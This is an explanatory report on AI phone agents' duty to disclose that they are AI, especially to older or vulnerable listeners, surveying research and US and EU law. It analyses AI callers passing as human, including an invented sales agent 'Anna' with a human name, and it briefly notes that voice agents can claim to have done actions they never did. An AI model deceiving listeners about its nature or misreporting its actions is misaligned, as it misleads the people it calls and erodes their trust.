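# Should AI voice agents disclose their artificial nature differently to more vulnerable listeners?

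## AI callers and what a disclosure has to achieve

An AI voice agent is a computer system that holds a spoken conversation, here usually by telephone. Companies and public bodies use voice agents both to answer calls and to place them. In an outbound call, the agent calls the listener, who has chosen neither the time nor the caller. Synthetic voices now sound human enough that the listener may not realise the caller is a machine. An identity disclosure is meant to prevent this by telling the listener that the speaker is an AI. The law requires one on some calls. But someone with poor hearing, a failing memory or limited knowledge of the language may miss or forget a statement that is clear to most listeners.

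### How a voice agent works

Most voice agents follow one of two designs. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), which tests eleven agents on simulated bank calls, describes both. A cascade runs three models in sequence. Speech recognition turns the listener's words into text, a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. The other design uses a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. In either design, other software may judge when the listener has finished speaking, look up records or carry out an instruction such as freezing a card.

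*Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), compares the strengths and weaknesses of each design. A cascade produces text between its stages, so an engineer can see where an error arose, but it adds delay and loses tone of voice. An integrated model can keep the tone and reduce the delay, but its decisions are harder to inspect. Some newer systems are "full-duplex", meaning that they listen while they speak. One of them, Moshi, has a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds, short enough to remove the pause before each reply that could reveal the speaker is a machine.

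In a cascade, the operator can insert a fixed disclosure at any point in the call by adding it to the text before the synthesiser reads it. With a speech-to-speech model, the operator can still play a recorded disclosure before the conversation starts, but what the listener hears after that depends much more on how the model behaves.

### What the calls are for

AI callers are used for both sales and debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which AI callers offered borrowers a loan renewal and did as well as proficient human staff. The paper itself studies debt collection at a Chinese online lender, using records of more than 22 million overdue debts from 2021 and 2022, some of which went to AI callers and some to people. The lender's AI call had four stages. The agent greeted the borrower and confirmed the name,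 then stated the sum overdue and asked for payment, usually within two hours. It sorted the answer into one of seven types, such as a promise to pay or a plea for more time, and replied accordingly. Then it repeated the consequences of not paying and ended the call. The business has grown since, and Futurism, summarising a WIRED story, reported that a single start-up, Altur, places over 2.5 million debt calls a month with AI agents.

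Clinics use voice agents for patient intake and appointment reminders, as Meyer and colleagues note. Public bodies use them for welfare checks. In a pilot called PALOMA, Madrid's city council used an AI to call people over 75 who live alone and ask them four questions, beginning with whether they usually feel alone. According to OECD's *PALOMA* (2026), the system made 5,163 calls and completed 2,071 conversations, and 646 people asked for a follow-up from the city. Madrid City Council's *Using natural language AI to detect loneliness in older people* (2024) advises anyone copying the scheme to be honest about using AI and to tell people this first.

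South Korea does this on a much larger scale. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half* reported that 128 of the country's 229 cities, counties and districts had introduced CareCall, a service from the internet company Naver. According to Naver (2026), the calls cover health, meals, sleep and mood, and the system recalls earlier conversations. Remembering what a listener said last week makes the caller more pleasant to talk to, and probably easier to mistake for a person.

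These uses reach very different people. The overdue borrowers in the Chinese data had an average age of 27, while Madrid's pilot called only people aged 75 or over. An operator therefore often knows a lot about who is likely to answer before the agent speaks.

### Why a telephone call is a hard place to disclose

The public dispute began in May 2018, when Google played recordings of its Duplex system booking a hair appointment and a restaurant table. The system's speech included "hmm"s and "uh"s, which made it sound more natural, according to *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018). The people who answered apparently had no idea they were talking to a machine, and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" (Fortune, 2018). Google's announcement had promised to be clear about the purpose of a call, and within days the company said it would build in disclosure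 as well.

A designer can easily disclose that a chatbot is an AI by keeping the words "AI assistant" at the top of the chat window. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, point out that such labels become less effective as users get used to them, and that whoever deploys the system can leave them out. Still, a user who wonders halfway through can look up and check. On an ordinary telephone call, the listener has only the voice and can't look back at a disclosure once the agent has spoken it.

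Phone calls also start differently from chatbot sessions. People choose to open a chatbot and usually know what it is. A phone call interrupts whatever the listener was doing, and after a lifetime of calls they are used to hearing a person. A disclosure would naturally come in the first seconds, when the listener is still turning down the radio and working out who is calling. Background noise and poor sound also make it harder to hear. Leviathan and Matias list both among the reasons their system misheard people, and the same noise reaches the listener.

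### Whether listeners can tell for themselves

Disclosure would matter less if people could still hear that a caller was artificial. Choi and colleagues describe the Chinese lender's synthetic voice as easy to recognise as not human, so its borrowers hardly needed to be told.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested a more recent kind of voice. They wrote openings for four scam calls, supposedly from a bank, a tax office, a lottery and a game show. A human speaker and a synthetic voice each delivered every script twice, once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Both voices used the same scripted "uh"s and "um"s. Twenty-two adults in the United States listened online, with one replay allowed, and answered "AI", "human" or "unsure". They were right in 37.5% of their 352 judgements. Individual scores ran from 2 to 14 out of 16.

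The paper calls this worse than chance, which is too strong. The researchers counted every "unsure" as an error, so 50% is the wrong yardstick; a listener who picked at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. A better guide is their measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of synthetic clips that a listener labels "AI", F is the share of human clips the same listener labels "AI", and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If a listener labels both kinds of clip "AI" equally often, d′ is zero. The average d′ was about zero. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight synthetic clips and five of the eight human ones.

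Listeners' explanations help account for this. They took hesitations, breathing and emotional tone as signs of a person, and the synthetic clips had all of these. Doubt gave them little protection, since 47% of participants said they were "very confident" in at least five of their judgements. Those who had taken cybersecurity training misjudged 9.6 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

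This experiment doesn't show how often people on live calls mistake an AI for a human. The participants knew that some clips were synthetic and only had to listen for them. Someone who answers the phone while cooking has no such warning and might well do worse. But a live agent has to respond, so it can reveal itself through a strange answer or a badly timed interruption, clues that a 15-second recording can't include. The human clips may also have made the synthetic ones seem more human by comparison, because they came from recruits reading out hesitations that somebody else had written. The synthetic clips all came from one tool and used male American voices. Only five participants were 60 or older, and no participants were retired, so the experiment doesn't show how older listeners compare with younger ones.

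In the opening seconds of a call, the sound of the voice is poor evidence of who or what is speaking, so the agent has to say it is an AI if the listener is to know.

### Four steps from statement to decision

A voice agent's disclosure that it is an AI works only if the listener hears it, understands it, remembers it, and uses it in deciding what to do.

In an invented example, an energy supplier's voice agent phones Mr Dunne, who is 79, at half past six to sell him a two-year tariff. It opens with "Hello, this is Anna, the virtual assistant at Northgate Energy, with some news about your bill." His television is on and he says his own hello over the middle of the sentence, so he hears only "Anna" and "energy". The disclosure has failed at the first step because he did not hear the words "virtual assistant".

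He may also hear every word but think a virtual assistant is a secretary who works from home, in which case he has not understood the disclosure. Or he may understand that Anna is a computer and then forget. The agent asks about his heating, he starts talking about the winter his boiler broke, and ten minutes later he asks her whether she has far to travel home. Or he may remember throughout the call that he is talking to software, and still agree to the tariff because Anna has been so patient and he does not like to disappoint her.

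That last failure is less odd given the research Gausen and colleagues cite, in which people were polite even to crude synthetic voices, and speech gave a stronger impression of a person than text did, although the users knew that the system was artificial. But people can make use of a disclosure and still be warm towards the caller. Some older South Koreans play the piano for their AI caller or invite it to lunch, knowing that it is a bot, according to ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026). This is not a failure of disclosure, because the fourth step requires only that listeners give the fact whatever weight it deserves in the decision at hand. Mr Dunne might give less credit to the caller's patience, ask for a human, or ask for the offer in writing. He would also have a practical reason to check, since Meyer and colleagues warn that a voice agent can announce that it has frozen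 a card when it has sent no such instruction.

Each step depends on the one before, so small losses build up. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the listeners who reach each step pass it. Then about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) pass all four. If the rate in another group is 80%, only about 41% do. The gap between the groups is ten points at each step but 25 points at the end, so looking at a single step would understate it.

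The operator's records don't show any of this directly. A log can confirm that the agent spoke the sentence, and perhaps that Mr Dunne was speaking at the same time. To find out whether he understood, the agent would need a comprehension check, which is a question whose answer shows whether the listener knows the caller is an AI.

Anna's opening also conceals a sale behind "some news about your bill." An intent disclosure would state what the AI is trying to get the listener to do, and for whom. A listener can know this without knowing that the caller is a machine, and vice versa.

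### What a designer can change

A designer can vary the wording, timing and frequency of the disclosure. The wording, such as "virtual assistant" or "I'm an AI, not a person", mostly affects whether the listener understands. Anna could have changed the timing by waiting for Mr Dunne to finish his hello, or repeated the disclosure just before asking him for a yes.

Timing also depends on who raises the subject. An AI caller can disclose proactively, without being asked, or on request, when the listener asks something like "Am I talking to a real person?" Gausen and colleagues want AI developers to build disclosure on request into the model itself, so that it works wherever a company deploys the model. That is a sensible minimum, but it helps only listeners who think to ask, and Bhatti and colleagues' participants were often confident when they were wrong.

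Frequency is the number of times the agent discloses. A reminder repeats the identity disclosure later in the same call or in a later call, in case the listener has forgotten it. A triggered reminder follows an event, such as a sign of confusion or a request for payment. In Mr Dunne's case, the question about Anna's journey home would be a good trigger.

All of these have drawbacks. Every added sentence lengthens the call, and listeners may tune out a statement they have heard before, much as they do a label on a screen. So it matters who gets the extra help. In this report, a vulnerable listener is someone who, because of age, health, literacy, language or circumstance, is more likely to miss or misread a disclosure, or to be harmed by doing so. Uniform disclosure treats every listener the same. Under audience-level adaptation, the operator sets the disclosure according to who a calling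 campaign is likely to reach, as Madrid could for its over-75s, without judging the individual. Individual-level adaptation relies on an estimate of how vulnerable a particular listener is, which the agent might have to make from half a minute of speech.

Should an AI voice agent change the wording, timing or frequency of its disclosure for vulnerable listeners, and if so, based on what knowledge of them? Or should everyone hear a disclosure good enough for Mr Dunne?

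## Finding the legal minimum in the United States

Before deciding whether Mr Dunne needs more disclosure than other listeners, a designer has to know what the law requires for everyone. In the United States, the federal rules come first because they govern whether the agent may place the call at all, but they don't require it to identify itself as an AI. A handful of state laws do, on some calls and in different ways, so the legal minimum depends on where the listener is and what the call is for.

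### What federal law requires of an artificial voice

The main federal statute is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules. Anyone who calls a cellphone or home line with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" needs the recipient's prior express consent, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. The Act covers only outbound calls, so a company may answer its own phones with an AI without this consent.

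In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice. It suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The following month the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. The ruling put AI voices under the conditions that already applied to recorded messages, so a company that meets those conditions may call with an AI. The title of the FCC's announcement, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates the ruling.

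The first condition is consent. State AG Report's *Don't Call Me (Auto), Mr. Roboto* notes that sales calls require written consent. For other calls, oral consent is enough. The caller must also name the responsible business at the start of the call and give a telephone number during or after the message. Within two seconds of naming the business, a sales call must offer an automated way to opt out. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful, and these damages can add up because a campaign may involve many calls.

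None of this obliges the caller to mention AI. Later in 2024, the FCC acknowledged in the Federal Register that its rules "do not require pre-call disclosures about the technology used". Companies that sell calling software often say the February ruling requires callers to disclose the AI, and a designer who relies on their guides will get the law wrong. Suppose Mr Dunne lived in the United States and had once signed a form agreeing to automated sales calls from Northgate Energy. Anna's opening already names the company, so if Northgate added its telephone number and the opt-out, the call would satisfy the FCC's rules on identification even without the words "virtual assistant".

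Federal law comes closer to requiring an intent disclosure. The Telemarketing Sales Rule, issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, requires the telemarketers it covers to promptly disclose who the seller is, that the purpose of the call is to sell something, and what is for sale. "Some news about your bill" would not meet that requirement. Debt collectors must similarly disclose that they are trying to collect a debt. Both requirements apply whether the caller is a person or a machine.

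Consent may not protect a vulnerable listener much. Someone may have given it years earlier, in a form that never mentioned AI, and not remember it when the call comes. A charity or other noncommercial caller can also use an artificial voice on a home landline without consent, up to three times in 30 days, if it offers an opt-out and keeps a do-not-call list. Older people are more likely to have kept a landline, so they are more likely to hear an unannounced artificial voice this way.

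According to Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates*, a law firm's note, listeners who have consented to calls can withdraw that consent by any reasonable method that makes their wish clear, and the caller then has ten business days to comply. This suits somebody who gets flustered by menus and simply tells the agent to stop calling. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for the commissioners' meeting of 30 September, would instead let callers designate one exclusive method. Consumer advocates accepted the idea on condition that the method is easy, automated and clearly disclosed. But if the method were a key press, a caller could disregard a spoken "please don't call again" from a person who had missed the instruction. An operator should check which version is in force before designing the opt-out.

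The February 2024 ruling is also open to challenge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, so a court could decide for itself whether a conversational AI has an "artificial voice". The ordinary meaning of the words favours the FCC's reading, and an operator would be unwise to run a campaign that is legal only if a court rejects it.

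### The FCC's proposal to require disclosure

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, which many people think the law already requires. The proposal would define an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call using any technology that generates a voice or text "using computational technology or other machine learning" to communicate with the person called. When asking for consent, callers would have to make clear that it covers AI-generated calls. They would also have to tell the listener, at the beginning of each call with an AI-generated voice, that the call uses AI-generated technology.

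The FCC also asked whether a special tone or a visual signal could serve as the disclosure, whether listeners should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other automated ones, and whether some kinds of call should be exempt. The proposal covers disability mainly among callers. It would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent and identification rules when they use a synthetic voice to make their own calls. The proposed opening disclosure would be the same for every listener, with no reminder later in the call.

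Consumer groups wanted a narrower rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, filed *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024) with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 24 other groups. They saw no need for an AI disclosure when a synthetic voice reads out words a person has chosen, such as the time of a medical appointment, because it makes no difference to the patient whether a human recorded them. They wanted disclosure when an AI holds a conversation, because the listener may think a person is answering. It would be given both when people consent to be called and at the start of the call. They wanted the same protection when an AI clones someone's voice or falsely claims to call from a business or government body.

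Their main example is a debt collection call. The borrower believes a person is asking about their income and pressing for payment, but the caller is a generative AI. It might confidently state something false, or make harsher demands of a borrower of colour because of bias in its training data. The risk of false statements is a good reason for disclosure, since a borrower who knows the caller is an AI has reason to check what it tells them. The risk of bias is a weaker one, because a borrower can't tell from one call whether others got better terms, and disclosure would not make the terms fairer.

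The argument sorts calls by what the machine does, regardless of who is listening. The groups want disclosure from every AI voice agent, which would include a clinic's reminder call if the patient could ask the voice to move the appointment. A designer can use this distinction to decide which automated calls need an identity disclosure, but not to decide whether one sentence at the start is enough for Mr Dunne.

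Industry groups opposed the proposal. According to Communications Daily's *Industry and Consumer Groups at Odds* (2024), the trade association USTelecom argued that bad actors would probably ignore new consent requirements, that more boilerplate in consent forms would tell consumers nothing useful, and that someone who has agreed to an artificial voice has already agreed to an AI one. The American Association of Political Consultants called the rule overly broad and costly for campaigns (AAPC, 2024). INCOMPAS, a telecoms group that filed with an association of cloud communications companies, stressed that business customers increasingly want AI to improve service and productivity (INCOMPAS, 2024).

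Criminals will ignore a disclosure rule, as they ignore rules on caller identification and consent. The rule can still govern lawful companies, which place the calls a designer is likely to be working on. The objection to boilerplate is stronger, but it applies to the consent form, not to a sentence the listener hears during the call. That sentence matters more when the form is less useful. The consultants have a point about breadth, since the proposed definition could include the simple synthetic reminders that the consumer groups wanted to leave out.

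The FCC has not turned the proposal into a rule. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists the proposal among long-term actions, with the next step "undetermined". The last event in its timetable is the end of the comment period in October 2024. As of December 2026, a designer should treat the text as a guide to what regulators once considered and not cite it as a legal duty.

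### The 2026 petition on political calls

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to loosen the federal rules by letting callers make noncommercial political calls to cellphones in an artificial voice, including an AI-generated one, without prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), issued on 4 September, invited comments until 5 October and replies until 19 October. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the request as still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

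The group proposed the same call limit, opt-out and do-not-call list that apply to noncommercial calls to landlines. It also accepted that the person called must not be charged for the call. These conditions do not include an identity disclosure.

Club for Growth's president, David McIntosh, argued that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as much as a message about a parcel, for which the FCC already allows exemptions. The group also said AI would let campaigns reach voters in more languages. That could help people with limited English, who would also need to hear any disclosure in the language of the call.

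Opponents expected many more calls. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, argued for the National Consumer Law Center that a limit of three calls per caller would do little because so many campaigns and committees could each make three calls. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the change would weaken a deterrent. A past case gives his warning some support. In 2020 two hoaxers sent calls to majority-Black areas falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest, and they received a TCPA fine of about $5.1 million, ABC News reported.

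The petition matters for disclosure because federal law gives most recipients warning of an artificial voice only when they are asked for consent. If the FCC removed the consent requirement for political calls without requiring disclosure instead, federal calling rules would allow a campaign's AI to call a voter who had never agreed to such calls and never say that it was an AI.

### When silence counts as deception

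A company can comply with the calling rules and still violate the Federal Trade Commission Act's general ban on deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that could affect their choices. A company can deceive people by leaving out a fact. An AI that gives itself a human name and describes its weekend on a sales call could easily meet this test.

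The same policy statement contains the nearest thing in federal law to a rule about vulnerable listeners. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the elderly, the FTC judges the effect on a reasonable member of that group. If a campaign calls only people over 75, for example, a phrase such as "virtual assistant" might mislead many reasonable people of that age even if it is clear to most adults. The operator could then be at fault for wording that would be acceptable in a general campaign.

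This supports audience-level adaptation only by analogy, because the FTC developed the principle for claims about products and its policy statement does not specifically address AI callers. The principle also concerns commerce, so it would not apply to a city that phones older residents to ask whether they are lonely.

### State laws that require a disclosure

State laws impose the explicit duties. The best known is section 17941 of California's Business and Professions Code, in force since 2019, which prohibits using a bot to deceive a person in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A disclosure that is clear and "reasonably designed" to inform people protects the operator from liability. But the law covers only bots that communicate "online", which it defines as on a public-facing website or application. It might cover a voice agent inside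 a shopping app, but it would not cover an ordinary call to Mr Dunne's landline.

California has a separate rule for telephone calls in section 2874 of its Public Utilities Code. It applies to equipment that dials stored or generated numbers and plays a prerecorded message. A live human must speak first, explain the call and ask whether the person is willing to hear the message, unless the person has already agreed to such calls or the caller is exempt. Since January 2025, the human must also tell the person if the message uses a voice that AI has generated or significantly altered.

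This is a demanding form of disclosure, because the listener hears it from a person and has to agree before the machine starts. But an operator could argue that a voice agent plays no "prerecorded" message, because it composes each reply during the conversation. This argument would be weaker if the agent played a fixed opening from a file.

Maine's law fits voice agents much better. Since September 2025 it has prohibited businesses from using an AI chatbot or similar technology with consumers in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the business clearly notifies them otherwise. The definition of a chatbot includes "aural" communication, and the law doesn't limit the duty to conversations that the consumer starts. The duty depends on the risk of confusion, so a current synthetic voice would probably trigger it, though the obviously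 artificial voice in Choi and colleagues' debt collection data might not have.

Breaking the Maine law also violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, which directs courts to follow the FTC's interpretations of deception, so Maine courts could apply the FTC's principle about targeted groups. If a voice agent calls a list of people over 75, the "reasonable consumer" may then be a reasonable person over 75.

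Utah mostly requires disclosure only on request. A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the person makes a clear and unambiguous request to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. "Are you a real person?" meets that test, but Mr Dunne's question about whether Anna has far to travel home almost certainly doesn't, even though it is better evidence that he needs the disclosure.

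Utah requires people in licensed occupations, such as medicine, to disclose their use of AI without being asked if the interaction is high-risk. An interaction can be high-risk because, for example, the AI collects health information or gives advice that someone might rely on for an important decision. On a call, the disclosure must be spoken at the start. The National Consumer Law Center recommended Utah's law to the FCC as a model in 2024, before the legislature narrowed this duty in 2025 to cover fewer licensed services.

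The 2025 amendment also added a safe harbour, a set of conditions that protect a business from enforcement. To qualify, the AI must disclose at the outset and throughout the interaction that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant. This is the only one of these general laws that rewards repeating the disclosure. The statute doesn't specify how often the AI must repeat it to satisfy "throughout", which is harder to settle for a voice than for a label that can stay on a screen.

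Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's newest law, the Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609), in late September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which reposted a report from Ars Technica, the law applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. These companies may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and the chatbot must clearly disclose that it is artificial. A customer who asks for a person must get one within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day.

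That right lets listeners act on the disclosure once they understand it. Whether it helps on an outbound call depends on how broadly the law defines "customer service". A call about a faulty meter seems to qualify, but a cold call to sell a tariff may not. A large company should check the statutory definitions before relying on either reading.

| Law | Trigger | When the listener must be told | Maximum penalty | Outbound calls | Vulnerable listeners or repetition |
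|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 17941 | Bot deceives someone online to sell or to influence a vote | Proactively, to avoid liability | $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law | Not ordinary telephone calls | Neither |
| California, section 2874 | Automatic dialling with a prerecorded message | Before the message, by a live human, unless the person agreed earlier | $500 per violation | Yes, but live AI conversation is uncertain | Neither |
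| Maine | AI could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | Proactively | $10,000 per intentional violation | Yes, in trade | Neither, though the standard may follow the audience |
| Utah | Generative AI in a consumer transaction or licensed service | On request; at the start for high-risk licensed services | $2,500 per violation | Yes | Repetition, in the safe harbour only |
| California, AB 1609 | Customer service chatbot at a company with $500 million in revenue | Proactively | $5,000, then $10,000 for each further violation | Depends on "customer service" | Neither in the reported terms |

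An operator that calls nationwide can't easily follow each state's law separately, because people keep their cellphone numbers when they move, which makes an area code a poor guide to which law applies. It is simpler to meet the stricter duties on every call by having the agent disclose unambiguously at the start, answer truthfully when asked, and repeat the disclosure during the conversation. The practical minimum for a commercial caller is therefore higher than what the federal rules require. Operators still need to check California's requirement for a live human introduction separately, because nothing the agent says can satisfy it.

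### Laws with timed reminders

The laws that require repeated disclosure concern companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

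New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to notify all users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations.

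SB 243 shows that a legislature will sometimes require more disclosure for a group it considers vulnerable. The law uses age, which the operator either knows or doesn't, and doesn't require anyone to judge how well a particular user understands. It therefore requires reminders for a sharp 17-year-old but not for an 80-year-old with dementia. Extending this approach to people with memory or hearing problems would require another way to establish who qualifies.

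Most business calls fall outside both laws, which exclude systems that only provide customer service. Reminders three hours apart would also be useless on nearly any telephone call; Mr Dunne lost track of what Anna was within ten minutes. Both legislatures had in mind a user who opens a companion app and stays for hours, perhaps becoming attached to it. California's instruction to take a break makes little sense for someone who did not start the conversation.

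Wellbeing calls are the likely exception. New York law defines an AI companion as a system that retains personal information from past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A version of South Korea's CareCall operating there would seem to meet that definition, so its operator would have to disclose that it is an AI at the start of the first call each day. A pilot like Madrid's, with four fixed questions and no memory of earlier answers, probably would not meet it.

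Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots offers a better model for repeated calls. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before the first use, whenever the user asks, and at the start of any conversation after a gap of more than seven days. Basing reminders on the time since the last conversation addresses forgetting more directly than timing them from the start of each conversation. If the rule applied to a service that calls every two weeks, it would require disclosure at the start of every call, but it would not help a listener who forgets halfway through.

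## Finding the legal minimum in the European Union

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires AI systems that talk with people to tell them that they are AI. The same rule covers callers that sell electricity, chase debts or ask pensioners if they are lonely. It sets no specific requirements for older or disabled listeners. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks designers to do more when an agent may reach vulnerable people, but it does so in guidelines on how it interprets the article, which are not binding.

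### What Article 50 requires

The main duty is in Article 50(1), which the European Commission's *Article 50* reproduces in its current form. Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. This does not apply when that would already be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". It also does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, though a public hotline for reporting crimes must still disclose that it uses AI.

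Article 50(5) requires the information to be "clear and distinguishable", to reach the listener no later than the start of the first exchange, and to meet any applicable accessibility rules. On a telephone call, the timing requirement puts the disclosure in the agent's opening words.

The article requires only an identity disclosure. It doesn't prescribe wording, mention reminders or require the agent to state its purpose. Under other EU consumer law, however, a trader who telephones a consumer to sell something must give its name and the call's commercial purpose at the start. Anna's "some news about your bill" would break that rule even if the next words were "I'm an AI".

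### Who owes the duty

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) applies only to providers. If Northgate Energy bought Anna as a finished product and used it unchanged, the software company that sold it would be responsible for the disclosure, but Northgate would be responsible if it had built Anna itself.

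Many deployments fall in between, because companies want the agent to speak under their own brand. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) advises businesses to consider whether modifying or rebranding someone else's system could make them a provider. A public body can also be a provider, as when a city commissions its own voice agent for wellbeing calls and runs it under the city's name.

The provider designs the disclosure, but the deployer decides whom to call, so the provider may not know that a customer has loaded a list of people over 75. The Commission nonetheless holds the provider responsible for keeping listeners informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. A careful provider would therefore prevent customers from deleting the disclosure and ask them whom they plan to call.

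Deployers have a separate duty under Article 50(4) to disclose deep fakes, a term that is broader in the Act than in everyday use. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it covers audio that would falsely seem authentic and that resembles someone who exists or "can plausibly exist". A company that uses a realistic invented voice for calls may therefore have to make its own disclosure in addition to its supplier's. Reed Smith notes that the Commission has not fully explained whether one statement can satisfy both duties. A plain "I'm an AI and this voice is artificial" would probably satisfy both, since it contains the information each requires. Leaving out this statement could also be a misleading omission under consumer law.

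The duty applies to providers outside the EU if people inside it receive the system's output, so it binds a US company whose agent calls customers in Spain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Agents already in use in August 2026 got no extra time to start disclosing.

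It is uncertain how soon fines will follow. The technology expert Bert Hubert said in a Dutch public radio report, NPO Radio 1's *AI-telefonist moet zich voortaan direct prijsgeven* (2026), that the Dutch government is very slow on enforcement and has about eight supervisors but no central one. In Reed Smith's experience, scrutiny of synthetic content currently comes mainly from consumer and data protection authorities.

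### How much weight the guidelines carry

The guidelines form the annex to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). In paragraph 5, the Commission calls them non-binding and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Part 1* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry on an earlier draft, predicted that national authorities would still follow the guidelines closely and would need to justify any divergence.

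Providers of voice agents have little other guidance. The EU has a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with other parts of Article 50, but it doesn't cover Article 50(1).

The European Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they did not become applicable that day. The Commission wrote in its covering note that formal adoption would wait until every language version was ready. The official download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now lists them as adopted. The page was last updated on 5 November and has the text in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, with Romanian missing. It gives no separate date for formal adoption and mentions no changes to the July text. The substance is unlikely to have changed, since translation was the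 only outstanding step the Commission had mentioned, but quotations are still worth checking against the adopted version.

### What the agent should say first

In paragraph 142 the Commission says that "clear" means noticeable, accessible and easy to understand, and that "distinguishable" means easy to tell apart from other information. A disclosure fails if people could easily miss it under normal conditions. It is normal to say hello while a caller is starting to speak, as Mr Dunne did, so a provider could arguably breach the article even if its log shows that the agent spoke the disclosure.

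For telephone calls, paragraph 37 recommends an explicit spoken statement at the beginning, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". In 2024, the FCC asked whether a tone could serve as the disclosure. The European Commission says a distinctive tone may help, particularly for people with impaired sight, but is not enough by itself.

Under paragraph 38, a notice in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", or a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) is also not enough on its own. Anna's "virtual assistant" is probably too vague, and the human name makes it worse. Under paragraph 35, the agent should explicitly convey its "artificial, non-human nature". "I'm an AI, not a person" does this more directly than the Commission's own example, which a listener might take to mean a person using clever software.

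Paragraph 31 adds that an AI agent must also disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission gives bookings and negotiations as examples, so a system like Google's Duplex would have to tell the restaurant that it is an AI and whom it is booking for. The wording of Article 50 contains no such requirement, and a court might decide that the Commission has gone too far. This makes little difference for sales calls, because consumer law already requires the company's name. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) presents this guidance on agents as part of the update to the May draft, so a designer working from a commentary on the draft could miss it.

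The duty applies to each person who interacts with the system. Paragraph 143 implies that if Mr Dunne passes the telephone to his wife, she needs her own disclosure. The same paragraph calls for a disclosure at the start of each interactive session, which for a weekly wellbeing service would mean every call. Paragraph 40, however, suggests that a notice before the first interaction with a particular person is usually enough. Repeating the disclosure at the start of every call satisfies either reading and takes a few seconds.

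### Vulnerable listeners and reminders

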